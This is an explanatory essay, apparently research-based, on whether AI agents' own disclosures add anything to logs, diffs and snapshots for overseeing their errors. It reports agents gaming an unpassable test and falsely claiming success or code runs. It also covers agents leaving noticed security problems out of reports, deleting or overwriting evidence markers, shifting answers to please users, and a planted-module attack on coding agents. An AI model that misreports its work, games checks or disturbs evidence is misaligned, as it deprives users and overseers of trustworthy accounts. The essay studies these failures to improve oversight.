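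Snapshots also cover less than their names suggest. To check that they can rebuild the same starting environment, Liang and colleagues record the contents of the task's files, but much less of the other applications:

- calendar events for the next 30 days
- the names of reminders
- the titles of notes
- the number of emails with certain labels or flags

The same snapshots can be used to compare the environment before and after a run. An agent could rewrite the body of a note, or delete an appointment six weeks away, without changing any of them, although a task's separate checks might cover more. Snapshots also commonly miss changes to remote services. Guo and colleagues point out that a snapshot of the isolated environment where an agent runs its local tools doesn't include an outside database the agent changed. Someone who restored only the local files could have a report that no longer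 matches the database.

Finally, a diff includes changes that other people and programs made during the run. Planarian guarantees consistent snapshots only if nobody else is changing the part of the service that the agent uses. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when records change in the middle of a task. In one of its tasks, an agent approves insurance claims, and the right amount is the smaller of the policy's current limit and the claim minus the deductible.

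Suppose an agent handles a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $700 during the run. The right amount is $800 before the change and $700 after it. If the final database holds an approval for $800 and a limit of $700, the before-and-after snapshots can't show whether the agent approved the claim correctly before the change or wrongly after it.

Mistakes of this kind were common in one of Kadu and colleagues' experiments, in which the location of a clinic session changed after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the review page gave no further information, and in 15 of 16 when that page showed the new location. To separate an agent's errors from faults in the test, the researchers log when each change took effect, which pages the application served and which of them reached the model. They add that even proof that a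 page reached the model doesn't establish that the model understood or used it.

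## Intent, noticing and scope: what the agent might know that the log lacks

Even with a complete trace and a diff, an investigator may not know why an agent made a change, whether the agent recognized the result as an error, or which other records it treated as at risk. The argument for disclosure is that the agent can supply these answers. This argument holds only if the log doesn't already answer the question and the agent's statement provides some information about the answer.

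### When a disclosure is redundant

Let L stand for the external records, D for what the agent discloses (which may be nothing), and Q for a question about the run. The disclosure is redundant for that question when

P(Q | L, D) = P(Q | L)

P(Q | L) is the probability a reader assigns to each possible answer to a question (Q) after drawing every conclusion the logs (L) allow. If the agent's statement changes none of these probabilities, it is redundant for that question, though it may still be informative for another.

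In the invented run, the agent deleted 230 customer rows instead of 200, restored 28, and reported only that the test accounts were gone. Suppose the trace includes all arguments and results, and the restore command copied back every real customer in the backup who was missing from the table.

| Question | What the records establish | Is a disclosure redundant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which real customers are missing? | The diff lists both | Yes |
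| Why did the command match 30 extra rows? | Its condition, "email address contains test", also matches names such as Testa | Yes |
| Why did the agent write that condition? | A misread request, a misunderstood table and a shortcut all fit | No, if the statement depends on what led to the condition |
| Did the agent treat the deletion as an error? | The restore command makes this very likely | Nearly |
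| Did it treat the repair as complete? | The command restored 28 rows, which fits either answer | No |
| Did the customers' orders disappear too? | Nothing, unless someone also compares the orders table | Not until someone makes that comparison |

Some invented numbers show how much a disclosure could add about the repair. Suppose a reader of the records sees a 50% chance that the agent knew two customers were still missing, meaning that the model had this information and could use it. Suppose agents that know this write "I could not find the other two" 80% of the time, while agents that miscounted the surplus as 28 write it 1% of the time. If the report contains the sentence, the probability that the agent knew rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01), or about 99%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.99), or about 17%.

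In this example, the sentence's absence is informative only because agents usually write it. If they wrote it 5% of the time, its absence would leave the probability almost unchanged, at about 49%.

The formula assumes a perfect reader, who learns nothing from a statement the agent composes entirely from L because they could have worked it out themselves. Such a statement can still help real readers, who overlook entries. A perfect reader gains information only if the statement depends on something outside L, such as computation inside the model.

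### Intent

The same delete command can come from a slip, a misreading or a choice. The agent made a slip if it correctly listed the 200 accounts and then wrote the wrong condition. It misread the request if it took "test accounts" to mean every address containing "test". It made a choice if it had evidence that the condition was too broad and used it anyway, perhaps because a precise condition needed more steps. A user might respond to a slip by requiring a count before each deletion, to a misreading by writing a clearer request, and to a choice by restricting the agent's permissions.

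However, an outsider can often infer the agent's purpose without asking. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a paper on training a model to answer questions about itself, includes a coding task with a test that no valid solution could pass. The agent wrote that it couldn't modify the tests and so needed to create a missing file. It then created a file whose only use was to satisfy the test. Anyone who read that text could tell the agent was working around the test on purpose.

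Investigators can also find causes by experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that collects 30 responses to a prompt and has a second model pick out an unexpected behavior. The second model then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs after each one. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

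In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma-3-27B called a tool to look up the goals of a channel named "xqc". That name also appeared in the prompt as the default value for a different tool, and when the researchers changed the default, the behavior disappeared. Without that test, a reader might suppose that the model had picked a well-known example, since xqc is a famous streamer. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

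These experiments measure tendencies, so they work best on errors that recur. If an agent writes a bad delete condition in one run out of 50, the error may not appear in 30 new samples. Karvonen and colleagues also filter out behaviors that change with minor rewording, because they want cases with a coherent cause. An investigator may also have to restore the files and databases an agent worked on before repeating its run. Disclosure would therefore be most useful for explaining one-time errors, if the model can report what led to them.

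### Noticing

An undo command in a log doesn't prove that the agent thought its first action was a mistake. Programmers often make a change, test it and reverse it on purpose, and coding agents can do the same. An agent might also reverse a correct change because a later command failed.

The best objection to this part of the argument is that the details of an undo often show whether the agent noticed its mistake. In the customer table, the restore command brought back real customers and no test accounts, which is hard to explain unless the agent had noticed the error. But suppose the agent had read "230 rows deleted" and gone straight to its report. It may not have noticed that the number was too high, or it may have noticed and left that out. The trace could be identical in both cases, and the second would give the user more reason to distrust the agent's other reports.

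An outsider could still test whether the model normally recognizes such a surplus. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a similar method to identify lies. The researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B a science question 15 times in neutral wording and treated an answer as the model's belief if it appeared at least 12 times. They then asked the same question after a sentence about a harmful purpose, such as designing a weapon. If the model gave a different answer in at least four of five samples, they counted that answer as a lie.

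Similarly, a user could show the model the request and the row count in several new sessions and ask whether anything was wrong. If the model flagged the surplus almost every time, it would be less likely that it had failed to report the error because it couldn't recognize it. The test wouldn't settle what happened in the original run, because a model may overlook a number in a long session that it would catch in a short prompt.

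### Scope

An agent that finds its own error also has to judge how far the damage reached. If it decides not to check something, that decision produces no tool call. When a trace contains no query of the orders table, for example, the agent may have had a good reason to rule out damage there, or it may never have considered the orders.

The best objection is that nobody should rely on the agent to judge whether the orders survived, because someone can check the orders table directly. If the agent doesn't realize that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders, it will leave the orders off its list of things at risk.

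This objection is stronger than the ones about intent and noticing. The agent learned about this particular database through its context, so a record of the full context holds the same information. Another model or a database administrator could read the same table descriptions and list what might be damaged. A disclosure such as "I did not check the orders" would still help a user decide where to start. But a user who treats the agent's list as the limit of the damage will miss whatever the agent missed.

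Intent and noticing are different because they are facts about the model itself. The value of disclosing them depends on whether a model's statements about itself draw on information that an outside reader doesn't have.

### Can a model predict its own behavior better than an outsider?

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, the philosophical term for a person's special access to their own mental states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns the idea into a test, in which a model with privileged access should report its internal state better than another model with the same external information. The test resembles the redundancy formula, with the other model as the reader of L.

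The researchers applied this test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They asked a model to write a sentence and say whether its own temperature was high or low. Its reports were no more accurate than the judgments of other models given the same prompt and sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, so they seem to have been judging the style of the text.

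In other experiments, researchers ask models to predict what they would do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early positive result, in which a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested newer models on questions about their own answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both models predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for a task would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of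 five samples did.

Zeng and colleagues also score each model by how much it improves on a simple rule based on how often each outcome occurs. Without this correction, a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Disclosures have the same problem. An agent that makes mistakes in 5% of its runs can be right 95% of the time by always reporting success, but its reports will never help anyone find the mistakes.

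Further training raised these scores in three model families, but didn't consistently make models better at predicting themselves than at predicting others. In one comparison, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In another, between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, models had an advantage in predicting their own behavior for one type of question.

In a stricter comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about one of the two models, then asked both whether certain edits to a prompt would change that model's behavior. They then repeated the experiment for the other model. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. In a related experiment, trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript.

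These results are evidence against privileged access, but they don't rule it out. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their models may still have been learning each other's general habits, and that an advantage might appear with more training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find an advantage for models trained to explain themselves, even over more capable outside models. One of its tests covered the effect of removing part of the input, a narrower version of the same task.

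*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that models' explanations of their own answers contain useful information. When other models had to predict how a model would answer related questions, seeing its explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These explanations helped more than those written by outside models, including stronger ones. Part of that advantage may have come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, which a good log could also give an outsider.

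### Can a model detect its own internal states?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states directly and asked the models about them. He recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that pattern while the model was answering a different prompt. He then checked whether the model reported an injected thought and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best.

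Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to distinguishing a slip from a choice. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it in the next turn. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answers differed because of its earlier internal state.

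That is evidence that a model's statement about its intentions can depend on something a trace doesn't record. But in the experiment, the model also falsely claimed a word that Lindsey had written as its own. An agent could similarly misreport the cause of a mistake if its activations happened to contain a related concept.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such experiments measure. They added a condition that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. The models also failed to distinguish the two conditions when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer. They may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell what.

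A report of that kind could still help someone running an agent. A message like "Something is wrong with the last deletion" would prompt a check, even if it didn't explain the error. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their result doesn't show that those models would have failed too.

Training can also improve models' detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a small amount of extra training raised detection of injected concepts to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The trained models named the concept correctly in up to 71.2% of cases. Still, detecting a concept that a researcher has inserted is a much narrower task than explaining why a delete command had the wrong condition.

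### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Training a model to explain itself could just teach it to repeat the explanations in its training data. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier behavior. The training also changed the behavior slightly, so in some cases the old explanation no longer matched what the model did.

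In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior 79% of the time on questions with planted hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed a part of the training that kept the model's behavior close to the original. A model's explanations can therefore follow its actual behavior instead of its training data, but only under some training conditions.

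*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* applies this kind of training to misconduct. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same model as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and its answers don't enter the assistant's conversation. The researchers first trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do and to identify hidden instructions from the assistant's replies. They then trained it to reason about how edits to a prompt would change the assistant's behavior, and based its rewards on what the assistant did.

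They tested the observer on five kinds of problem, including lies, cheating on coding tests, and answers that changed to please the user. The scores below are average AUROCs. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen case of misconduct above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Observer role in the same model | 0.907 |
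| Assistant with similar training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model with the transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant answering a direct question, without extra training | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Without extra training, the assistant's own answers were less useful than an outside model's reading of the transcript. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The outside model identified the claim as false. A trace would also have shown that it was false, since it would contain no call to run the code.

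The observer improved most on answers that changed to please the user and on estimates that shifted because of unrelated information about values. A log is weakest on these kinds of question because the transcript may contain no sign of what caused the answer.

The researchers take the low scores of Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's internal state. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because both models also scored well below GLM-5.3, the outside model that had no such training, and may have been weak at the task for other reasons. The gap between the observer (0.907) and GLM-5.3 (0.828) is a more cautious estimate. That gap nearly disappeared when the methods included reasoning before giving a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822.

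The study covers one model, and its test of cheating on code has only 40 items. The transcripts came from runs with reasoning switched off, which made the outside model's task harder. The outside model answered prewritten yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent that discloses a mistake has to raise the subject itself.

The experiments support a limited version of the premise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. An agent's explanation of its own error may therefore contain information that the log lacks, but a user can't assume that it does.

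### Reasoning text as a record of what drove an action

Reasoning text might make a separate disclosure unnecessary if it reliably recorded why a model acted. Researchers commonly test this by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint. Pan reports in *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log* that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in Anthropic's tests, its reasoning text mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

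That model dates from early 2025, so the figure may not apply to current ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested at most two to four models each, and that the link between Claude models' reasoning text and their answers varied considerably across tasks.

Pan argues that the figure limits how much we can rely on reasoning text as evidence, and he calls a trace that is right 60% of the time a plausible narrative. But the hint tests measure how often reasoning text leaves out one particular influence, not how many of its statements are true. A model could describe every step of a calculation correctly and still omit the hint that led it to the answer.

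Pan's argument is stronger when it concerns actions. An agent can write "the permission check passed" after skipping the check, and only the record of tool calls can establish whether it ran. If the agent's reasoning text and that record disagree about what happened, an investigator should believe the record.

Reasoning text is useful but incomplete evidence of an agent's reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that both reasoning text and explanations written for users helped other models predict behavior. But when Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning text. In some cases the text was misleading about the cause.

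Monitoring models through their reasoning text also appears to work less well as they become more capable, according to OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites. An investigator can use this text only if someone has stored it, and most of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions contained none.

### Accounts at the time and accounts on request

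An agent can describe an error as it happens or explain it later when someone asks. Many experiments on self-explanation test the later explanations. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, added their question to the end of a finished transcript, so the model could read the same text as an outsider when it answered.

A later account can still draw on more than that text. When a language model continues a transcript, it uses the activations for all the earlier words. Given exactly the same text, the same model produces essentially the same activations again. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Qwen 32-billion-parameter model could use its earlier states to detect a concept they had injected earlier in the conversation.

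By default, the model reported the injection only 0.3% of the time. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, that rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. They also found signs of detection inside the model that weakened in its final layers. A model that denies having noticed something may therefore still have had usable information about it.

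In practice, this connection to earlier states is easy to lose. Software that runs agents may replace the early part of a long session with a summary or remove old reasoning text. A user may also ask for an explanation in a new session, or after the provider has replaced the model. The explanation is then a reconstruction from whatever text remains, and it adds nothing for a perfect reader who has the full trace.

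The wording of a question can also shape the agent's explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models may give coherent but misleading explanations because they tend to agree with users, make things up or have other biases. It adds that a model can explain the same answer differently each time. A user who asks "Why did you ignore my instruction?" implies that the agent read the instruction and chose to disregard it. The agent may accept that explanation even if it misread the instruction. Asking a neutral question several times would show whether the explanation is stable, though a stable explanation can still be wrong.

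An account given at the time has an advantage that doesn't depend on introspection, because the agent writes it before the outcome is known. Suppose the agent in the customer example had written, before the restore command, "The condition matched 230 rows instead of 200, so I need to restore 30." When the command then restored only 28, a reader would know that the agent had the right number and would have reason to think the repair was incomplete. If the agent gave the same explanation only after the user had found two customers missing, the reader couldn't tell whether it had counted 30 at the time or worked out the number afterwards.

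## Experiments that compare log, final state and report on the same run

Comparing an agent's final report with its running commentary, its commands and the files it left behind often shows whether the agent missed a problem or saw it and left it out. A user who reads only the report can't tell which happened. Several research teams made this comparison in 2026.

### A planted file

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents a one-sentence data-processing task in a folder that also held a planted Python file. The file had the same name as one of Python's standard libraries, so Python would load it instead of the library if it searched the working folder first. Once loaded, the planted file wrote a small, harmless marker file to disk and passed everything on to the real library, so the task continued normally. In a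 real attack, the planted file could have done anything that the agent's own Python programs had permission to do.

Fifteen models made six attempts each, for 90 trials. In half, the planted file had the name of a library that programs usually load directly, and in the other half, the name of one that other libraries load in the background. The researchers kept the agents' text, commands and outputs, and a file monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every file that was created, changed, renamed or deleted. The researchers counted the planted code as having run only if the command history and the file monitor both confirmed it.

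The code ran in 23 of the 45 trials with direct loading and 39 of the 45 with background loading. The table shows how many of those 62 runs left each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Runs, out of 62 |
| --- | --- |
| File monitor and command history together | 62 |
| A file at the marker's location when the run ended | 56, of which 4 had other contents |
| A remark by the agent, at any point in the run, that shows awareness of a risk | 46 |
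| A mention of the problem in the final report | 13 |
| A mention in the final report that doesn't deny the code ran | 10 |

The first row is 62 by definition, since those two records were used to decide what counted. The agent made a remark showing awareness in 46 runs, while its report mentioned the problem in only 13. Yang and colleagues defined awareness broadly, to include noting that the file writes something when a program loads it, or suspecting that the task is a test. But in 28 of the 62 runs, the agent explicitly identified how the planted file took the library's place. In 18 of those 28, it did so only after the code had first run, so it had worked out what had gone wrong. The report still left the problem out in at least 15 of the 28.

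An agent's failure to mention the problem in its report was therefore poor evidence that it hadn't noticed. Forty-nine of the 62 reports didn't mention the problem, and at least 33 of those came from agents that had shown awareness of it earlier. That minimum assumes that all 13 reports that did mention it also came from agents that had shown awareness earlier. It is unclear whether the agents noticed in the other 16 cases, because models differ in how much of their reasoning text they expose.

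These results favor logs over reports, since anyone who read the whole trace could have found the remarks, but the agents themselves wrote those remarks. A file monitor alone would have shown a new file in an unexpected place, and an operator who hadn't planted the code would still have had to work out that the file mattered. In most of these runs, the trace contained a statement that would have been a disclosure if the agent had repeated it to the user.

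GPT-6 Astra was the only model that never ran the planted code. In all six trials it started Python from outside the folder and wrote nothing about a risk. The trace shows the safe commands but not whether the model had recognized the danger or works that way by habit.

In three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem, the agent wrongly denied that the planted code had run. The file monitor had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. The denials may have been honest errors. The library works the same way whether or not the planted file loads first, so the code, like the calculator in Holmwood's test, could run without the agent's knowledge.

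### When agents disturb the evidence

Agents deleted the marker in 6 of the 62 runs and overwrote it in 4. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, deleted it in one run and replaced it with a summary of the task in another. The study doesn't establish whether agents that deleted the marker were tidying up or hiding something, and the folder would have looked the same to a user in either case.

Although ten markers were damaged, a simpler check that used only the state of the marker agreed with the full audit in 89 of the 90 trials. The timing of the check explains this agreement.

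- A check for any file at the marker's location at the end of the run would have missed the six deletions. It would also have raised a false alarm in one trial, where the agent had made the planted file safe and then saved its own report at that location. It would have agreed with the audit in 83 trials.
- A check for the marker's original contents at the end would have avoided the false alarm but missed the four overwritten markers as well as the six deleted ones. It would have agreed in 80 trials.

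The check agreed in 89 trials, and its one error was the false alarm. It very probably had access to the marker's history, which the file monitor could supply, because two snapshots would have given the wrong answer in 7 to 10 trials, depending on what the program looked for. A record of the environment's state can therefore be almost enough to show whether something happened, if it covers the whole run.

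The researchers also knew where to look because they had chosen the marker's location, an advantage that an operator watching for unknown problems would not have. The agents used one simple framework and its default instructions, which didn't ask for a security report. Three attempts per model in each condition are too few to rank the models.

### What a reader can answer from each record

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a coding session a reader can reconstruct from different records of it. The study, called CTXGAP, uses 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects in which hidden tests check each fix. The agent received four instructions in turn: investigate without changing the code, fix the bug, test the fix and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers saved the session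 after each step.

A language model then read the saved record and listed facts about the work, such as failures, decisions and risks. It turned a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers. The same model, acting as a reader, answered each question three times from each kind of record, and a judge gave full, half or no credit. The agent also answered the questions, in a copy of its session where it made no further tool calls. The scores below cover 4,799 questions.

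| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full context without reasoning text | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| The full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |
| The agent itself | Its own session | 93.6% |

These figures favor the redundancy claim. A reader with the full context did almost as well as the agent, and the difference of 0.9 points is within the uncertainty of the two scores. A reader with only the reports did far worse, so the log is the better choice if only one is available. The gap remained in the 30 tasks where the hidden tests confirmed the fix. At the final step of those tasks, a reader with only the reports scored 57.1%, compared with 91.9% for one with the full context, even though the agent had just received an explicit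 instruction to assess the remaining risk.

One session on pytest, a Python testing tool, contains something close to a silent repair. To compare test results with and without its patch, the agent backed up its changed files and put back the original versions. The command then failed before any test ran. The agent restored the patch from the backup, tried again and reported the later results without mentioning the failed attempt. On a question about this episode, the reader with the reports got no credit in three tries, while the reader with the full context was right all three times. The trace included every step, but comparing the state before and after the session would have missed the episode.

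### Why the test could hardly find private knowledge

The close match between the agent and the outside reader doesn't show that agents have nothing to add to a log, because the test covered only what the record contained. Xu and colleagues took every question from the recorded session and dropped those on which the reader with the full context scored zero. The agent might have had information that it never wrote down and that no tool returned, such as why it chose one command over another.

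The choice of questions matters more here than the filter. The filter removed only 56 of the 4,855 original questions, 54 because they failed the full-context requirement and two because the task description already answered them. Removing them changed the gap between the reports and the full context by about half a point. Because the answers were already in the log, a disclosure could add little for a careful reader, whatever the model knew. The experiments on introspection come closer to testing for knowledge that only the model has, though mostly on artificial cases.

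The full context also includes the model's own words, so it is broader than the external records that the redundancy claim is about. Removing the reasoning text lowered the score by 3.7 points, but no reading condition consisted of tool calls and results alone. In one session on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent worked out that, with some custom user accounts, a password change followed by a visit from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. It wrote this in its analysis but left it out of its reports. A system recorder doesn't log conclusions of that kind, but an outside reader could see this one because the model had written it down during the session.

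Finally, the reader knew from each question what to look for. One question was why the risk of a server error was more extensive than the agent had first believed. Anyone given that question already knows that there is a risk and that the agent's estimate of it changed, which is roughly what they would have learned from a disclosure. A supervisor who opens a log of 167,000 characters has no such question. The 92.7% therefore measures how well a reader finds an answer when they already know there is something to find.

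The main weakness in the measurement is that one model, HY4-preview, wrote the questions, answered them as the reader and did much of the grading. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with a DeepSeek model on the same sessions and found a gap of 39.8 points between the reports and the full context, close to the original 40.7. The 37 tasks weren't chosen at random and included too many easy ones. Across all 76 tasks the team had collected, the gap was 43.8 points.

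### Mentioning a problem and explaining it

A report can mention an event but omit details the reader needs. In another Django session, the agent reported that it had tested its fix with a fake version of a database program. It didn't identify the two scripts it had written for the test or explain what each one did, so the reader with the reports couldn't answer a question about them.

Two annotators examined 195 facts that a reader of the reports had failed to recover. With the sample weighted to represent all such facts, one annotator found that the reports had mentioned 55.4% of the lost information in too little detail and had never mentioned 42.1%. The other annotator's figures were 59.2% and 33.7%.

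Xu and colleagues then tried to repair 99 of the insufficient mentions in two ways. Adding another mention of the event changed the reader's score by −0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, indistinguishable from no effect. Adding evidence from the session, such as the relevant command and its output, raised the score by 0.189 compared with the extra mention.

The second figure probably overstates how much the evidence helped, because the researchers selected the evidence with the reference answer in view. In 11 cases it shared much of its wording with that answer, and without those cases the gain was 0.138. The zero for bare mentions is also a narrow result, because all 99 reports already referred to the event and a second reference had little to add. The reader also couldn't open the log, and a short admission is useful mainly because it prompts the reader to follow up. For example, "I deleted too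 many rows and restored most of them" would score badly on a question about which customers are missing, but a user who read it would know to check the customer table.

The researchers also rewrote reports from the full context, keeping them about as long as the originals. On the sessions used for this, the reader's score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. A version that focused on the kinds of fact most often lost scored about the same, at 75.7%. Length is therefore only part of the problem, since the agents' original reports gave some of their space to less useful information.

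In a separate test, the researchers kept the original reports and added a summary. They scored the summary on facts that a reader couldn't have inferred from those reports.

| Added to the original reports | Typical length in characters | Score on facts that a reader couldn't infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | — | 1.7% |
| An ordinary progress summary | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| A summary with fixed headings | 3,184 | 28.1% |
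| A summary aimed at the categories most often lost, kept short | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| The same, without the length limit | 5,694 | 60.2% |

An ordinary request for a summary produced almost no new information. A request that named four categories (failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment) produced a lot, but the answer was more than three times as long. An operator who wants to hear about failures should probably ask for them explicitly, although the agent would then be reporting them because it was asked.

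The team also tested whether the omitted facts affected supervision, using a model as the supervisor. The model read the reports along with one fact that they had either omitted or already included, then wrote the next instruction. An omitted fact changed the instruction more often than an included one, by 18.9 percentage points. But when someone checked seven of the new instructions by hand, only one clearly addressed the omitted fact. This is weak evidence that the extra information led to better decisions, and no human supervisors took part.

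### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked what agents claimed at the end of long, difficult jobs. Their benchmark asks a coding agent to build another agent from a written requirement, extend an existing agent, or raise an existing agent's score on a measurable target. The researchers compared the final reports from the building and score-raising jobs with the actions in the trace, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received during the job. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

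| Final report | Number | Contradicted by the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial work or failure | 21 | 0 |

The agents' reports contradicted other evidence from their runs in several ways. Qwen3.6 reported that a web-research agent was complete and validated and that all its citations resolved, although one round earlier the evaluator had given both test cases 5 points out of 100 and found no matching citations. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero throughout, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which its notes showed the delivered version had got worse.

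That last omission resembles the planted-file trials. The agent had noted the problem while working, but the user would have found it only in the trace.

A small test by a single author, which nobody else has repeated, gave a more extreme result. An agent attempted four tasks on web pages with each of two models, 20 times per combination, for 160 runs in total. A program then checked the final page against a condition that the agent never saw. In 91 runs, the agent failed but reported success. It never reported a failure, though five other runs reached the step limit before it came to a conclusion.

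In related runs with an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent sometimes logged in correctly and then clicked "Logout". It cited the "Login" link on the resulting page as proof that it had logged in. The trace shows the extra click and the final page shows that the agent was logged out, so either record would have exposed the false report.

The author also broke the session halfway through the login task, which made the login page reappear. One of the two models, Mistral Small, reported this conspicuous failure in 18 of 20 runs.

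### How much an admission or a silence tells the user

Together, these studies suggest that users have good reason to believe an agent when it admits a failure, but learn little when it reports no problem. There is more evidence for one of these claims than for the other.

The main evidence for believing admissions is the 21 in AgentSWE that the record didn't contradict. If the nine contradictions had been spread at random among all 61 reports, all nine would have involved claims of completion only about 1.6% of the time. The difference is therefore probably not luck, though the reports came from just five models and aren't fully independent. The sample is also small. Even if 13% of such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about one time in 20.

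The tasks were also so hard that an admission of failure was likely to be true. On the building tasks, the best model averaged 19.1 points out of 100, and 20 of the 50 runs scored zero. An agent that added "this is only partly working" to every report would nearly always have been right without detecting anything. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the existing record contradicted it, and a vague admission is hard to contradict. The 18 admissions in the browser test don't show how often agents admit to mistakes they didn't make either, because the author had broken the session in every one of those runs. Measuring that would require collecting admissions on tasks where agents usually succeed.

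In the planted-file trials, a report could mention the file without admitting that it had run. Three reports falsely stated that it hadn't, and these would have counted as mentions. A user who read one of them might have worried less than a user whose agent hadn't mentioned the file at all.

The evidence about silence is firmer because it comes from several settings. In the planted-file trials, the code ran in 62 of 90 runs, or 69%. Suppose none of the 28 clean runs mentioned the problem, the assumption that makes silence most reassuring. Then 77 runs were silent, and the code ran in 49 of them, or 64%. Reading a report that didn't mention the problem would have lowered a user's estimate that the code had run by five points. To bring that estimate below 10%, agents would have had to report the problem in about 95% of the runs where it occurred, instead of 21%.

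A report that mentions no mistake is also weak evidence when mistakes are rare. If 5% of runs contain a mistake and agents mention it 21% of the time, with no false alarms, a silent report lowers the chance of a mistake from 5% to 4%. These rates come from particular tasks and prompts, and they can change a lot. In the browser test, the same model went from no admissions to 18 in 20 when the failure became obvious. The 160 runs also cover only eight combinations of model and task, so they are weaker evidence about agents in general than 160 different tasks would be.

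The browser exception also supports the redundancy claim. If agents admit mainly the failures that are obvious on the page or in an error message, their admissions come when they add the least to the log. A disclosure would be more useful after an error that returned a success message, as in the planted-file trials. The agents in those trials often recognized the problem without an error message, and at least 33 of them wrote about it during the run but left it out of the report. An operator might be able to correct that omission through instructions or training more easily than it could improve a model's ability to notice its own errors.

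## Studies of real coding sessions

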